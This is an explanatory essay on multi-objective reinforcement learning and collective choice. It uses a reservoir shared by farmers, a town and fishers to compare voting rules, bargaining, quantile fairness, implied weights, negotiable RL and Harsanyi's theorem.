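Showing the spread of outcomes helps in choosing a policy. *Multi-Objective Model-based Reinforcement Learning for Infectious Disease Control* (2020) describes a tool that gives policymakers a range for the predicted costs of each option and lets them choose again at every decision point.

### Narrowing the set with questions

Many people find it easier to say which of two plans is better than to state weights. Finding the best plan by direct comparison takes three questions for four plans and 999 for a thousand. Software can ask fewer questions if it assumes a formula for the official's preferences. If the formula is a weighted sum, an official who prefers Q to P must have weights with $8w_2 > 9w_1$, so that one answer rules out 53% of the possible weights.

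Assuming a weighted sum can also distort the result. Suppose the official cares most about whoever does worst, and prefers R to S, and S to both P and Q. No weights fit these answers, because no weighted sum ranks R first. The software may treat one answer as a mistake and recommend S. A reviewer should ask the official again about the plans whose answers fit the formula badly. More flexible models can avoid this. Osika and colleagues mention a 2018 method by Zintgraf and colleagues that learns preferences with Gaussian processes, which need not assume a weighted sum.

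Zeng collects the user's preferences during training. In each round, the user picks a favourite from the policies found so far, and the algorithm searches only for policies that improve on it. In tests with artificial users, this tended to be faster than learning the whole front when the user cared mainly about one objective, but the search could get stuck.

An early answer can also settle the outcome. If T were among the first plans found and the official picked it, the search would then look only for plans that beat T. Without lotteries, only S does, so the search would never find R. The user can go back to an older policy, but only one that the algorithm has already found.

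### Changing the policy during use

A system can also start with one policy and switch when people object. *AI apology* (Harland, Dazeley and colleagues, 2023) tested this with a simulated household robot. The robot had to collect rubbish and return home without leaving a table out of place or running over a cat's tail. In both room layouts, it could not finish the job without causing at least one of these harms.

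The robot first learned policies for eight combinations of priorities. After that it stopped learning and followed a cycle:

1. Act according to the current policy.
2. Check whether the user is upset, and whether the robot has just caused one of the listed harms.
3. If both are true, apologise, give that harm a higher priority and switch to the matching policy.

In the second layout, a user who cared only about the cat got what they wanted. Averaged over the eight starting priorities, the share of episodes in which the robot spared the cat rose by 85 percentage points, while the share in which it spared the table fell by 84. In the first layout, a user who cared about the table did less well. The robot spared the table 51 points more often but finished its job 44 points less often. Switching policies could not help because the robot had never learned the longer route that would have let it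 spare the table and finish the job.

A user who objected to both harms had the worst experience. In the second layout, the robot disturbed the cat, apologised and did it again in every episode, apologising 800 times in total. It nearly always identified the complaint correctly, but it had no policy that spared both the table and the cat. Repeated complaints about the same harm are therefore a sign that the set lacks a policy people need.

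These results are optimistic in one respect, because the robot could read the simulated user's mood perfectly. Even so, it often apologized for the wrong thing. In the first layout, with a user who cared only about the cat, 8% to 29% of its apologies were accurate, depending on the starting priorities.

*Adaptive Alignment* (Harland, Vamplew and colleagues, 2024) extends the idea in a framework that has not yet been tested. The system starts with a default policy, reads facial expressions or tone of voice, and moves step by step along the Pareto front. It keeps a separate profile for each user and loads it when that person returns. Separate profiles work when people take turns, but the farmers, the town and the fishers all use the lake at once, so they need a single policy.

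The system then needs a rule for whose reactions count. If the operator always switches to the favourite plan of whoever complained last, the plans rotate, and how long each group gets its favourite depends on how quickly and how often it complains. The town notices water restrictions within days, while the farmers see their harvest only in autumn. A reviewer can count complaints and policy changes by group and, on fixed dates, ask the quiet groups for their views.

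Harland and colleagues acknowledge that the system corrects itself only after something has gone wrong, and they suggest combining it with methods that predict preferences. The approach suits small, reversible harms. It does not suit harms as serious as flooding a town, because the operator should know the residents' preferences before that happens.

*Auction-Based Online Policy Adaptation for Evolving Objectives* (Shabadi and Mallik, 2026) replaces human reactions with an auction. Each objective has its own trained policy. At regular intervals the policies bid for control, and the highest bidder chooses the actions until the next auction. A penalty proportional to the bid discourages exaggeration. Shabadi and Mallik prove that, under certain conditions, the policy with the most to gain from control wins.

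At the reservoir, with one auction per season, the farmers gain 9 by winning, since they get 10 if they win and 1 if the town does. The town gains 8 and the fishers 4, so the farmers win every season. If the town reports in half-weeks, its gain doubles to 16 and it wins every season instead. The penalty keeps bids in line with the rewards, but it can't make different people's rewards comparable. That matters less in Shabadi and Mallik's own example, a robot feeding cats in a shelter, because all the objectives there are of the same kind.

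### Bargaining and voting

Sometimes no official has authority over all the stakeholders, so they have to bargain or agree on a voting rule. Osika and colleagues give the example of the Nile, where Ethiopia, Sudan and Egypt have conflicting interests in how four reservoirs release water.

A standard bargaining rule picks the plan with the largest product of everyone's gains over the fallback, which is what they would get if the talks failed. If the fallback leaves every reservoir stakeholder with nothing, the rule picks S. If it leaves the farmers and the town with 3 each and the fishers with nothing, the rule picks R, because S would give the farmers and the town no gain. A party can therefore get a better deal by improving its own fallback.

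Now suppose the three groups vote on two plans at a time, with one vote each. The farmers and the town prefer R to S, so R beats S by two votes to one. R ties with P and Q because the fishers get 4 from all three plans and abstain, while the farmers and the town split. S beats P and Q by two votes to one. R is therefore the only plan that never loses.

But if the engineers used a learning method that keeps only policies that are best for at least one set of weights, the stakeholders cannot vote for R. S then beats both remaining plans, so the choice of algorithm has decided the result even though the stakeholders voted honestly.

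Adding T, which S dominates, can also change the result. Under the Borda count, each voter gives a plan one point for every plan ranked below it, and tied plans share their points equally.

| Plans on the ballot | P | Q | R | S | T | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P, Q, S | 2.5 | 2.5 | – | 4 | – | S |
| P, Q, R, S | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 | – | R and S tie |
| P, Q, R, S, T | 5 | 5 | 7 | 8 | 5 | S |

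The fishers rank T between S and R, so adding T widens the gap between S and R on their ballot. The farmers and the town rank T below both, so the gap on their ballots stays the same. An organiser who wants S to win can therefore bring that about by adding a bad plan like T.

Engineers can unintentionally change which policies stakeholders get to choose from. d’Almeida and Mossé (2026), in *Design Principles for Tabular Multi-Policy MORL in Infinite Horizons*, describe several ways a learning algorithm can discard good policies. For example, it may compare a policy with well-tested estimates against one it has rarely tried, or compare totals over different lengths of time. They also warn that discounting can change which policies are on the front.

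Suppose the farmers' return of 10 under P arrives after 20 weeks and their return of 4 under R after 5 weeks, and the designer applies a discount factor of 0.9 per week. The farmers' returns become about 1.2 and 2.4. If the other groups' returns don't change, R dominates P, which removes the farmers' favourite plan from the set. Before a vote, a reviewer should ask for the list of discarded policies and the reason for each, then check whether restoring any of them changes the winner.

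### Ranking a policy by the share it beats

A list of plans is convenient for voting, but a real environment has far too many policies to list. Alamdari and colleagues avoid the list by using the occupancy polytope, the set of all possible tables of discounted visits. Let $\mathcal{O}$ be this polytope and $V_i(x)$ stakeholder $i$'s return at point $x$. The rank of a return $v$ is the share of the polytope's volume that does no better:

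$$F_i(v) = \frac{\operatorname{vol}\{x \in \mathcal{O} : V_i(x) \le v\}}{\operatorname{vol}(\mathcal{O})}$$

A policy with a rank of 0.8 for the town is at least as good for the town as 80% of all policies. Doubling the town's returns or adding a constant to them leaves every rank unchanged, so the method avoids the problem of units. It also makes several familiar rules usable.

At the reservoir, the polytope contains every lottery over the five plans. R is better than 57% of these lotteries for the farmers and 63% for the town, but none for the fishers, because it gives them 4, the least they can get.

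**Quantile fairness** chooses the policy that gives every stakeholder a rank of at least $q$, with $q$ as high as possible. For a given $q$, the algorithm computes the return each stakeholder needs and uses a linear program to check whether a single policy can provide all of these returns. It raises $q$ if one can, lowers $q$ if none can, and repeats. The returns act as floors, but the designer doesn't have to set each one.

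Alamdari and colleagues prove that $q$ can always reach at least $1/e$, or about 37%, however many stakeholders there are. Their proof picks the policy at the polytope's centre of gravity. By a theorem of Grünbaum, any flat cut through the centre of gravity of a convex solid leaves at least $1/e$ of the volume on each side. For each stakeholder, the policies no better than this one make up one side of such a cut. No higher guarantee holds in general, but $q$ can be much higher in a particular problem, such as the reservoir, where the best $q$ is 67.5%.

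Under the **proportional veto core**, a group with a given share of the stakeholders can veto the same share of the policies. At the reservoir, each stakeholder can veto a third. The fishers can block R, the town can block P, and the farmers can block Q and S, so only lotteries survive. The core is never empty if the veto power is very slightly reduced. To find a policy in it, the $n$ stakeholders take turns removing the part of the set they like least, each about $1/n$ of the original volume. The algorithm then picks the policy with the highest total from what is left.

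**Approval voting** counts how many stakeholders give a policy a rank of at least $\alpha$. The **Borda count** adds up the ranks all stakeholders give it. The table shows the lotteries these rules choose, with rounded probabilities.

| Rule | P | Q | S | Farmers | Town | Fishers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantile fairness | 28% | 29% | 43% | 4.40 | 4.17 | 5.72 |
| Borda count | 23% | 24% | 53% | 4.13 | 3.98 | 6.11 |
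| Approval, $\alpha$ = 90% | 0% | 40% | 60% | 2.20 | 5.40 | 6.40 |
| Quantile fairness, T left out | 36% | 37% | 28% | 4.76 | 4.50 | 5.10 |

Approval at 90% serves the farmers badly. No lottery can satisfy all three stakeholders at that level, and the town and the fishers are the only pair that a lottery can satisfy together. Once they both approve, what the farmers get doesn't affect the rule's choice.

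The last row shows a problem with the whole approach. Nobody would choose T, yet deleting it from the model cuts the fishers' return from 5.72 to 5.10. T gives the fishers 7, so including it improves a random lottery for them and raises the return they need to beat the same share. Listing one gate setting as two nearly identical actions would also shift the volumes. The result no longer depends on the units of the rewards, but it still depends on how the engineer lists the actions. A reviewer should merge or split a few actions and see how much the chosen policy changes.

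These rules also choose random policies and judge them by average returns. Stakeholders who care about each season separately might still prefer R.

### Computing the winner

Some of these rules are hard to compute. If each of $n$ stakeholders approves only their very best policies, no efficient algorithm can guarantee much more than $1/\sqrt{n}$ of the highest possible number of approvals (about 1% for 10,000 stakeholders), unless P equals NP. Approval voting is also NP-hard for any $\alpha$ above 7/8, but it is easy for $\alpha$ up to $1/e$ because some policy then satisfies everyone. Alamdari and colleagues leave open how hard the Borda count is to compute, but they prove that a policy with quantile fairness $q$ gets at least a fraction $q$ of the best Borda score.

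In practice, standard optimisation software could solve problems of moderate size. In one simulation, a single inspector monitored five warehouses, with 243 states and six actions. Each stakeholder cared about some of the warehouses, and the size of the penalties varied at random between stakeholders. Every voting rule took less than ten minutes to run. Estimating the ranks from 500,000 random policies took up to two hours on 20 parallel processes.

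The table gives averages over ten simulated cases. The Gini index measures inequality, so lower is better, and Nash welfare is the geometric mean of the returns, so higher is better. Both use returns rescaled to the range 0 to 1.

| Rule | Gini, 5 stakeholders | Nash, 5 | Gini, 10 stakeholders | Nash, 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest sum | 0.439 | 0.050 | 0.202 | 0.574 |
| Worst-off first | 0.286 | 0.221 | 0.213 | 0.466 |
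| Approval, 80% | 0.123 | 0.519 | 0.135 | 0.674 |
| Approval, 90% | 0.079 | 0.529 | 0.126 | 0.675 |
| Borda count | 0.023 | 0.536 | 0.103 | 0.680 |
| Quantile fairness | 0.019 | 0.536 | 0.063 | 0.647 |

Quantile fairness gave the most equal results, and with five stakeholders it did so without any loss of Nash welfare. With ten, the Borda count scored slightly higher on Nash welfare. The two rules at the top did badly partly because they used the original rewards, whose scales differed at random, while the scores use rescaled returns. The experiment shows how much arbitrary units can hurt results, but a rule that added up the rescaled returns would have been a fairer comparison.

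The method needs a known model of the environment, and Alamdari and colleagues say that scaling it beyond thousands of stakeholders, states or actions will require better algorithms.

### False reports, defaults and missing people

The tests by Zeng, by Harland and colleagues in 2023 and by Alamdari and colleagues all used simulated people, so they reveal little about how real stakeholders would behave. Osika and colleagues complain more generally that researchers mostly assume what decision-makers need instead of studying them. They cite one exception, a study by Dy and colleagues (2022) that measured how a chart's complexity affects the speed and accuracy of decisions.

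Stakeholders may misreport their preferences. By the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, any reasonable voting rule for three or more options sometimes lets a voter gain by submitting a false ranking. In the Borda count with four plans, R and S tie at 5 points. The fishers are indifferent between P, Q and R, but if they rank R last, R drops to 4 and S wins. The farmers could also rank S last. If both groups do this, Q, the farmers' worst plan, wins with 5.5 points.

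One sign of manipulation is a group ranking a popular compromise last when the group's measured returns give it no reason to. Alamdari and colleagues think manipulation would be harder if the system learned people's rewards from their behaviour, because a group would then have to act against its own interests to mislead the system. A town might still waste water for a month if doing so would win it a better plan for years.

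Defaults influence the choice less visibly. In Harland and colleagues' framework, the first policy stays in place until someone reacts, and the system can update the default from the average of its users' preferences. Users in a minority then start with a policy that suits other people and have to complain to change it. If few people leave the default, the rest may be satisfied or may not know they have a choice. The designer can find out by giving different groups of users different defaults. If most people keep whichever policy they started with, the fact that they keep it is weak evidence that they prefer it.

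Some people affected by a policy have no say in choosing it. Vamplew and colleagues require the objectives to cover everything that any stakeholder considers relevant, and the choice of policy to reflect everyone's interests. Meeting the first condition does not guarantee the second. Giving the downstream wetland village its own objective keeps T, which the village prefers to S, in the set of candidate policies. But even if the village also gets a vote, S still beats T by three votes to one. A guaranteed minimum or a veto would protect the village better than a vote, but someone first has to notice that the village is affected. A reviewer can check for overlooked groups by listing everyone the dam affects, removing those who voted, answered questions or complained, and calculating what the chosen plan gives the rest.

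## Working out which weights a chosen policy implies

Stakeholders who vote, bargain or agree on minimum returns can settle on a policy without discussing weights. A reviewer can then look for weights under which a weighted sum would have picked the same policy. These implied weights express the choice as exchange rates, such as how much grain the farmers gave up for one more week of town water. People can dispute such a rate more easily than a list of gate settings.

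### The test

Let $\mathbf{v}$ be the value vector of the chosen policy and $\mathbf{V}^{(1)}, \dots, \mathbf{V}^{(K)}$ those of all available policies, including the chosen one. The reviewer solves a small linear program:

$$\min_{\mathbf{w},\,\epsilon} \ \epsilon \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i w_i V_i^{(k)} \le \sum_i w_i v_i + \epsilon \ \text{ for every } k, \qquad \sum_i w_i = 1, \quad w_i \ge 0$$

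The shortfall $\epsilon$ measures how far the chosen policy scores below the best available one under the weights $\mathbf{w}$ that suit the chosen policy best. If the shortfall is zero, no available policy scores higher under $\mathbf{w}$, so $\mathbf{w}$ is a set of implied weights.

When lotteries are available, the reviewer only has to list the deterministic policies. *A Single Deep Preference-Conditioned Policy for Learning Pareto Coverage Sets* (2026) notes that the attainable value vectors form a convex polytope, and a weighted sum always reaches its maximum at a corner. *Policy Iteration for Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (2014) uses almost the same program, with probabilities of hidden states in place of the weights, to discard plans that are never best whatever an agent believes about the hidden state of the world.

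A real dam has too many policies to list. If the model is known, the reviewer can adapt the linear program in *The Max-Min Formulation of Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Park, Byeon and colleagues, 2024), which finds the best weighted sum. The program has one variable for each state and one for each weight, and one constraint for each pair of state and action. Subtracting the chosen policy's weighted sum from the program's objective gives the shortfall. If the policies were learned by trial and error, the reviewer can compare the chosen one only with others found in training, so the shortfall may look too small.

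A zero shortfall doesn't prove that a policy is undominated. A plan worth (10, 0, 4) would have zero shortfall with all the weight on the farmers, although P dominates it. The reviewer should therefore check that some set of strictly positive weights also gives zero shortfall.

### What the weights pin down

Many sets of weights can fit the same choice. To find the range, the reviewer holds the shortfall at zero and solves the program again for the lowest and highest possible weight on each stakeholder.

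| Chosen policy | Farmers' weight | Town's weight | Fishers' weight | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.30 to 1 | 0 to 0.53 | 0 to 0.64 | 0 |
| Q | 0 to 0.47 | 0.34 to 1 | 0 to 0.60 | 0 |
| S | 0 to 0.36 | 0 to 0.40 | 0.36 to 1 | 0 |
| Any lottery over P and Q | 0.30 to 0.47 | 0.34 to 0.53 | 0 to 0.36 | 0 |
| Any lottery over P, Q and S | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.36 | 0 |
| R | none | none | none | 0.79 |
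| T | none | none | none | 1.00 |

Choosing a single plan leaves the weights largely undetermined. S is optimal under about a quarter of all possible weights, and even P, which gives the town only 1, is optimal with weights of 0.47 on the farmers and 0.53 on the town. Choosing a lottery over P and Q fixes the ratio of the farmers' weight to the town's at 8:9 but leaves the fishers' weight largely undetermined. Only a lottery that gives P, Q and S all positive probability determines all the weights, at 16:18:19 for the farmers, the town and the fishers.

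Even these weights don't determine how much each stakeholder gets. The lottery chosen for the worst-off stakeholder gives everyone 4.79, and the lottery that met the floors gives (5.44, 4, 5), but both imply these weights.

Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, points out that bargaining parties who agree on weights have only chosen a face of the Pareto front, and some points on that face may leave a party worse off than having no agreement. He suggests changing the parties' utilities very slightly so that the front curves and each set of weights corresponds to a single point.

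Errors in the estimated returns make the weights even less certain. If every return could be wrong by 0.05, a shortfall of up to 0.1 may be due to estimation error alone. If the worst-off lottery is allowed a shortfall of that size, the fishers' weight could be anywhere from 0.28 to 0.38 rather than 0.36, and the reviewer can no longer tell whether the fishers or the farmers have the larger weight.

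### Choices that no weights fit

R lies outside what Hayes and colleagues call the convex hull, the set of policies that are best for some weights. Every linear program has a partner, called its dual, with the same optimal value. The dual of this test finds the largest equal gain that a lottery could give every stakeholder over the chosen policy. For R, that gain equals the shortfall of 0.79, and the worst-off lottery achieves it by raising everyone's average from 4 to 4.79.

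People who knew about that lottery and still chose R either refused to use lotteries or cared about what happens in each season. Both positions are reasonable, but no weighted sum of average returns can express either. The reviewer should record the reason instead of reporting the nearest weights, because readers would take 16:18:19 to mean that the stakeholders were willing to make trades they had rejected.

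T fails for a simpler reason, because S gives every listed stakeholder 1 more. Choosing T looks like a mistake, but the reviewer may have left out a stakeholder, such as the downstream wetland village, which gets 6 under T and 1 under S. With a column for the village, T scores at least as well as S whenever the village's weight is one sixth or more.

### Units and benefits

If the town reports in half-weeks instead of weeks, the weights for a lottery over P, Q and S change from 16:18:19 to 16:9:19. The town's share of the total weight falls from 34% to 20%, although the operator runs the same lottery. R's shortfall also changes, from 0.79 to 0.95. Weights can't be interpreted without their units, so it is safer to publish an exchange rate, such as 9/8 tonnes of grain per field for one extra week without water restrictions.

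Giving a group a high weight is also different from treating it well. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2022), in *(Machine) Learning What Policies Value*, audited PROGRESA, a large anti-poverty programme in Mexico. They estimated how much each kind of household gained in consumption, child health and school attendance. They then looked for the weights that best explained how the programme had ranked households, allowing for errors in the ranking.

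The programme was more likely to select indigenous households, but those households gained so much more from it that the ranking implied a weight 11.7% lower for them than for other households. Anyone who looked only at who received the money would have concluded that their weight was higher. The ranking also implied a weight 5.7% higher for each additional person in a household, and 32.8% lower if the head had a high school education.

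These weights are consistent with the programme but may differ from what its designers wanted. The method assigns no value to any outcome the analyst leaves out. If a biased official ranks people by race but the analyst leaves race out, the bias can show up as a preference about income. Björkegren and colleagues therefore recommend including characteristics that might reveal favouritism as well as those officials mean to prioritise.

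### Why equal treatment can imply unequal weights

Nobody chose 16:18:19 for the worst-off lottery. The weights follow from a rule that treats all three stakeholders alike, and duality explains how.

Take any weights that add up to 1. A policy's weighted sum is then an average of its returns, so it can't be lower than the smallest return. The best weighted sum available is therefore a ceiling on what any policy can guarantee the worst-off stakeholder. Putting all the weight on the farmers gives a ceiling of 10, which is correct but useless. Equal weights give 5. The lowest ceiling is 4.79, at 16:18:19, and the worst-off lottery reaches it:

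$$\max_{\pi} \min_i V_i^{\pi} = \min_{\mathbf{w}} \max_{\pi} \sum_i w_i V_i^{\pi}$$

Under equal weights, P scores highest because it gives the farmers 10. Moving weight from the farmers to the others lowers P's score, and the highest score falls until P, Q and S tie. Any further change in the weights raises the score of at least one of them.

Park and colleagues turn this into a learning method for unknown environments. It trains a policy for the current weights, estimates which small change in the weights would lower the best weighted sum, makes that change and repeats. Because the best weighted sum is a convex function of the weights, any local minimum in the search over weights is also a global minimum.

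In a test on a simulated road junction with heavier traffic from the north and south, the method learned weights of 0.43 for the north, 0.30 for the south, 0.15 for the east and 0.12 for the west. The worst-served road had a return of −1,455, compared with −2,397 when the system maximised the plain average (returns are negative because they measure waiting time). The rule protected whichever road was doing worst, and the busy roads needed larger weights to keep up. A reviewer who saw only the weights might wrongly accuse the city of favouring drivers from the north.

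Because P, Q and S tie under 16:18:19, the method also needs a way to choose between them. Park and colleagues add a small bonus for randomness, which makes the best policy for each set of weights unique. At the reservoir, the learned weights would then differ from 16:18:19 by the tiny amount needed to make the system choose the three plans in nearly the same proportions as the worst-off lottery.

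### When the parties make different predictions

All of this assumes that the parties agree on how likely each outcome is. When they disagree, no fixed weights may describe an undominated policy's later decisions. Critch, and later Desai, Critch and Russell (2018), in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, proved that such a policy has to shift priority towards whoever predicted the observations better. If party $i$ starts with weight $w_i$ and gave probability $P_i(o)$ to what the system then observed, its new weight is

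$$w_i' = \frac{w_i\, P_i(o)}{\sum_j w_j\, P_j(o)}$$

Two parties with equal weights who gave the observation probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 end up with weights of 0.8 and 0.2.

The weights can shift after an observation because each party judges the policy in advance by its own forecast. At that stage, the policy still maximises a fixed weighted sum of what the parties expect. But each party's expectation is an average over possible observations, so a party that thinks an observation unlikely hardly cares what the system does after it. The system can therefore favour the other party in that case while barely reducing the first party's expected outcome. If everyone makes the same predictions, the probabilities cancel and the weights stay fixed, as in Harsanyi's theorem.

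Suppose the reservoir's operator will choose between P and Q after the winter, and the winter doesn't affect what the plans deliver. The fishers get 4 under either plan. The farmers think a dry winter has a probability of 0.8, the town thinks 0.2, and both start with equal weights. The farmers' weight rises to 0.8 if the winter is dry, and the town's does if it is wet. The operator then runs P after a dry winter and Q after a wet one. The farmers therefore expect 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 1 = 8.2, and the town expects 0.8 × 9 + 0.2 × 1 = 7.4. Both prefer this to a coin toss between P and Q, from which they would expect 5.5 and 5.

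It is in effect a bet on the weather. Fixed weights of 8:9 could reproduce it here, because P and Q then tie and the operator could choose between them according to the winter. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) gives an example where tie-breaking is not enough. Two people value a whole cake at 30 and half a cake at 20. One is 90% sure that the cake will be red, and the other is 90% sure that it will be green. If the whole cake goes to the person who predicted its colour, both expect 27. Fixed weights applied after the colour is known cannot give both of them 27, however ties are broken, and splitting the cake gives each only 20.

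A reviewer who examines the reservoir only after a dry winter sees the operator run P and infers a weight of at least 0.47 on the farmers. But the whole agreement is consistent with any starting weight on the farmers from 0.18 to 0.78. To audit such a policy, the reviewer has to apply the test to the returns each party expected at the start, based on its own forecast.

### Why a party might regret agreeing

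The farmers' 8.2 and the town's 7.4 add up to 15.6, but no plan gives them more than 11 in total, so at least one party is too optimistic. If four winters in five really are dry, the town will average 2.6 instead of 7.4. The losses can also build up. If the weights carry over and neither party changes its forecast, three dry winters in a row leave the town with a weight of less than 0.02.

Desai and colleagues observed this in a small simulated grid with two goals. One party wanted the agent to reach goal 1 and believed that every move would succeed, while the other wanted goal 2 and believed that one move in five would slip. In a world without slips, the agent first headed for goal 2, then turned towards goal 1 after eight successful moves in a row. The second party expected a good result until the turn, when its expected reward dropped sharply. In a world with slips, the first slip permanently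 cut the first party's weight to zero, because that party had considered slipping impossible.

A party in that position has a reason to abandon the agreement. In an interview with Filan (2020), Critch says that he doesn't offer the theorem as a recommendation, and that it exposes a trade-off between cooperation and fairness. Letting people bet on their own forecasts makes them more willing to sign, but it rewards whoever had better information. The town may need water just as much after a dry winter as after a wet one, yet it can lose priority because its forecaster was worse.

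Critch would like the parties to share information before they commit. The theorem assumes that they already know each other's forecasts and still disagree, which is rarely true of a town and a farmers' association with separate hydrologists. His 2017 paper does not settle how to stop parties from misreporting their beliefs to gain priority. A guaranteed minimum would limit the damage, but it removes much of the bet's appeal. If the operator may use only single plans and must give both parties at least 4 every season, only R remains, and each party expects 4 instead of the 8.2 or 7.4 that led it to sign.

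## Does choosing later only postpone the aggregation?

Whichever method the designers use, the dam ends up running on one plan or one lottery over plans, and somebody gets less than another plan would have given them. A sceptic can therefore argue that keeping the returns separate only moves the aggregation from the start of the project to its end. This is partly true for a shared lake, because the farmers, the town and the fishers cannot all have their favourite plan, and some of them lose out under a vote just as they would under a set of weights.

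The sceptic can also argue, more strongly, that every consistent way of settling the conflict amounts to a weighted sum, so the designers might as well have picked the weights before training. Ghasemi and Crowley (2025) take a similar worry seriously in *Toward Virtuous Reinforcement Learning*. They call the choice of a policy from the Pareto set "fundamentally underdetermined" and ask whether designers can avoid reducing all ethical guidance to a single reward. They suggest that if designers can't, the cause may be a structural limit of standard reinforcement learning.

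### Harsanyi's theorem

The main support for the stronger claim is Harsanyi's 1955 theorem. *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025) derives it from two conditions. First, each person's ranking of lotteries and the group's ranking satisfy the four axioms of expected utility theory. Second, the rankings satisfy a Pareto condition: the group ranks one lottery at least as high as another if it is at least as good for everyone, and strictly higher if it is also better for someone. If both conditions hold, the group ranks lotteries by a weighted sum of individual utilities.

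Their proof uses two people, Ann and Bob, who both like bananas most and coconuts least. On each person's scale, a coconut is worth 0 and a banana 1. Suppose Ann is indifferent between an apple and a 60% chance of a banana with a coconut otherwise, so an apple is worth 0.6 to her. A strawberry is worth 0.5 to Bob. On the group's scale, a coconut each is worth 0 and a banana each is worth 1. A banana for Ann and a coconut for Bob is worth $w$, and the reverse is worth $v$. The unknown $x$ is the value to the group of an apple for Ann and a strawberry for Bob.

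1. Compare two coin tosses. In the "together" toss, either Ann gets the apple and Bob the strawberry, or both get coconuts. In the "apart" toss, one of them gets their fruit and the other gets a coconut.
2. Each person has a 50% chance of their fruit either way, so by the Pareto condition the two tosses are equally good for the group.
3. The "together" toss is worth $0.5x$.
4. An apple for Ann alone is as good as a 60% chance of a banana for her alone, so it is worth $0.6w$. A strawberry for Bob alone is worth $0.5v$. The "apart" toss is therefore worth $0.5(0.6w + 0.5v)$.
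5. It follows that $x = 0.6w + 0.5v$, a weighted sum.

The second step is the one to question. In the "apart" toss someone always ends up with a coconut, while in the "together" toss that happens only half the time. Anyone who cares about the worst-off person in each outcome will prefer the "together" toss. Stakeholders who prefer plan R to a lottery over P, Q and S may be objecting for the same reason. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk cite several philosophers who accept the Pareto condition for certain outcomes but reject it for lotteries, and others, including Diamond, who reject independence.

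The sceptic can reply that returns do not measure how much people care about them. If a season's return of $x$ is worth $-1/x$ to each stakeholder, so that losing a unit matters most when little is left, R has the highest total utility, at −0.75 compared with −0.79 for S. R then maximises a weighted sum of utilities instead of returns. The theorem still holds, but the designers would have needed to know the utility formula before training.

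The theorem also describes only one person's ranking. Harsanyi explains in a note to *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* that "social preferences" always means one individual's judgements about social welfare. Two officials can both satisfy his conditions and still disagree, and the theorem gives them no way to resolve the disagreement. For example, one official weights the returns equally and picks P, while the other gives the town a weight of 1.2 and picks Q.

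The weights are uncertain in other ways too. Harsanyi's original condition concerned only indifference, and he noted that ruling out negative weights takes a further postulate. In *Observable Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, Mononen repeats an objection by Sen, Broome and Weymark that nobody can separate the weights from the scales of the utilities, but finds that separating them is often possible when people depart from expected utility. Critch and Russell showed that fixed weights can fail when the parties make different predictions.

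### What a single reward can express

A reward is Markovian if it depends only on the current state and action. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, consider rules that rank all policies by the stakeholders' expected returns. They prove that a single Markovian reward can produce the same ranking only if the rule is equivalent to a weighted sum of those returns.

The proof describes each policy by its table of discounted visits. Every return is a linear function of this table, including the return under the single reward. If two policies give every stakeholder the same returns, the rule ranks them equally, so their returns under the single reward must also be equal. The return under the single reward can therefore change only when some stakeholder's return changes, and because it is linear, it must be a weighted sum of the stakeholders' returns.

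Skalse and Abate describe this as a version of Harsanyi's theorem for reinforcement learning. Harsanyi, however, gives reasons why a group should rank options by a weighted sum, while Skalse and Abate show that strict rankings, floors and the worst-off rule are not weighted sums, except in special cases such as when one stakeholder does worst under every policy.

In the reservoir example, P and Q both score 1 under the worst-off rule, while an even lottery between them scores 4. No single reward can reproduce this, because the lottery's return would be the average of the other two, so if P and Q tie, the lottery must tie with them. A single reward cannot reproduce a floor of 4 for the town either. If the operator starts with P and gradually raises the probability of Q, each step is at first an improvement because it brings the town closer to its floor. Once the probability passes 3/8, the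 town has reached its floor, and each further step makes the outcome worse by reducing the farmers' harvest. Under a single reward, the return would change at a constant rate, so it could not rise and then fall.

The sceptic can still point out that when lotteries are available, every undominated policy is best for some weights, so a weighted sum could have produced the same winner even if it ranked the losers differently. Skalse and Abate add that any fixed plan, even R, is optimal under some single reward. For R, the reward can be 0 for every action R takes and −1 for every other action. But that reward only copies R's gate settings and does not depend on harvests or water, so nobody could have written it down before choosing R.

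Skalse and Abate care about the full ranking because training rarely finds the best policy. Under the weights (16, 18, 19), the lottery that is best for the worst-off stakeholder is also optimal. P ties with that lottery at 254, and R scores 212. If training produces only P and R, the weights select P, which gives the town 1, while the worst-off rule selects R, which gives it 4. Choosing one of these rules is therefore not equivalent to choosing weights.

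A single reward function cannot always express even a plain sum. Skalse and Abate cite a result by Pitis and colleagues on sums of rewards with different discount factors. If the farmers' discount factor is 0.9 and the town's is 0.5, the weight of the farmers' rewards relative to the town's grows by a factor of 1.8 at every step, or about 19 over five steps. The best gate setting at a given lake level then depends on how much time has passed, so a Markovian reward can express the sum only if the state includes the time.

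### The "reward is enough" dispute

Reinforcement learning researchers have argued over a more general version of this question. *LEMUR* (2026) describes the reward hypothesis as a key premise of the field. The hypothesis is that maximising a single number can adequately capture any goal. In 2021, Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton argued that maximising reward is enough to account for intelligence. They held that a single reward can represent weighted combinations of objectives, trade-offs over time and attitudes to risk, and they regarded multi-objective methods as solutions for special cases. Vamplew and co-authors replied in *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021), disputing that the single-reward approach is the more general one.

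Later results allow parts of the list to be checked separately. Markovian rewards can express weighted combinations but not, in general, attitudes to risk. Skalse and Abate prove that if two Markovian rewards rank every possible sequence of events in the same order, and the discount factor is at least 0.5, then one return is a positive multiple of the other plus a constant. Changing the step-by-step rewards therefore cannot, in general, turn a return of $x$ into $-1/x$. It can in some environments, but the designer would need to know the environment in detail, and the reward could stop working if the environment changed.

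The single reward does better on other points. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) points out that having several drives does not by itself refute the hypothesis. A fixed formula can combine them, and if the weights vary with circumstances, designers can add those circumstances to the state. Constraints are harder to handle because a floor may require a policy that acts at random, as in the monitoring problem, whereas a single reward always has an optimal policy that is deterministic.

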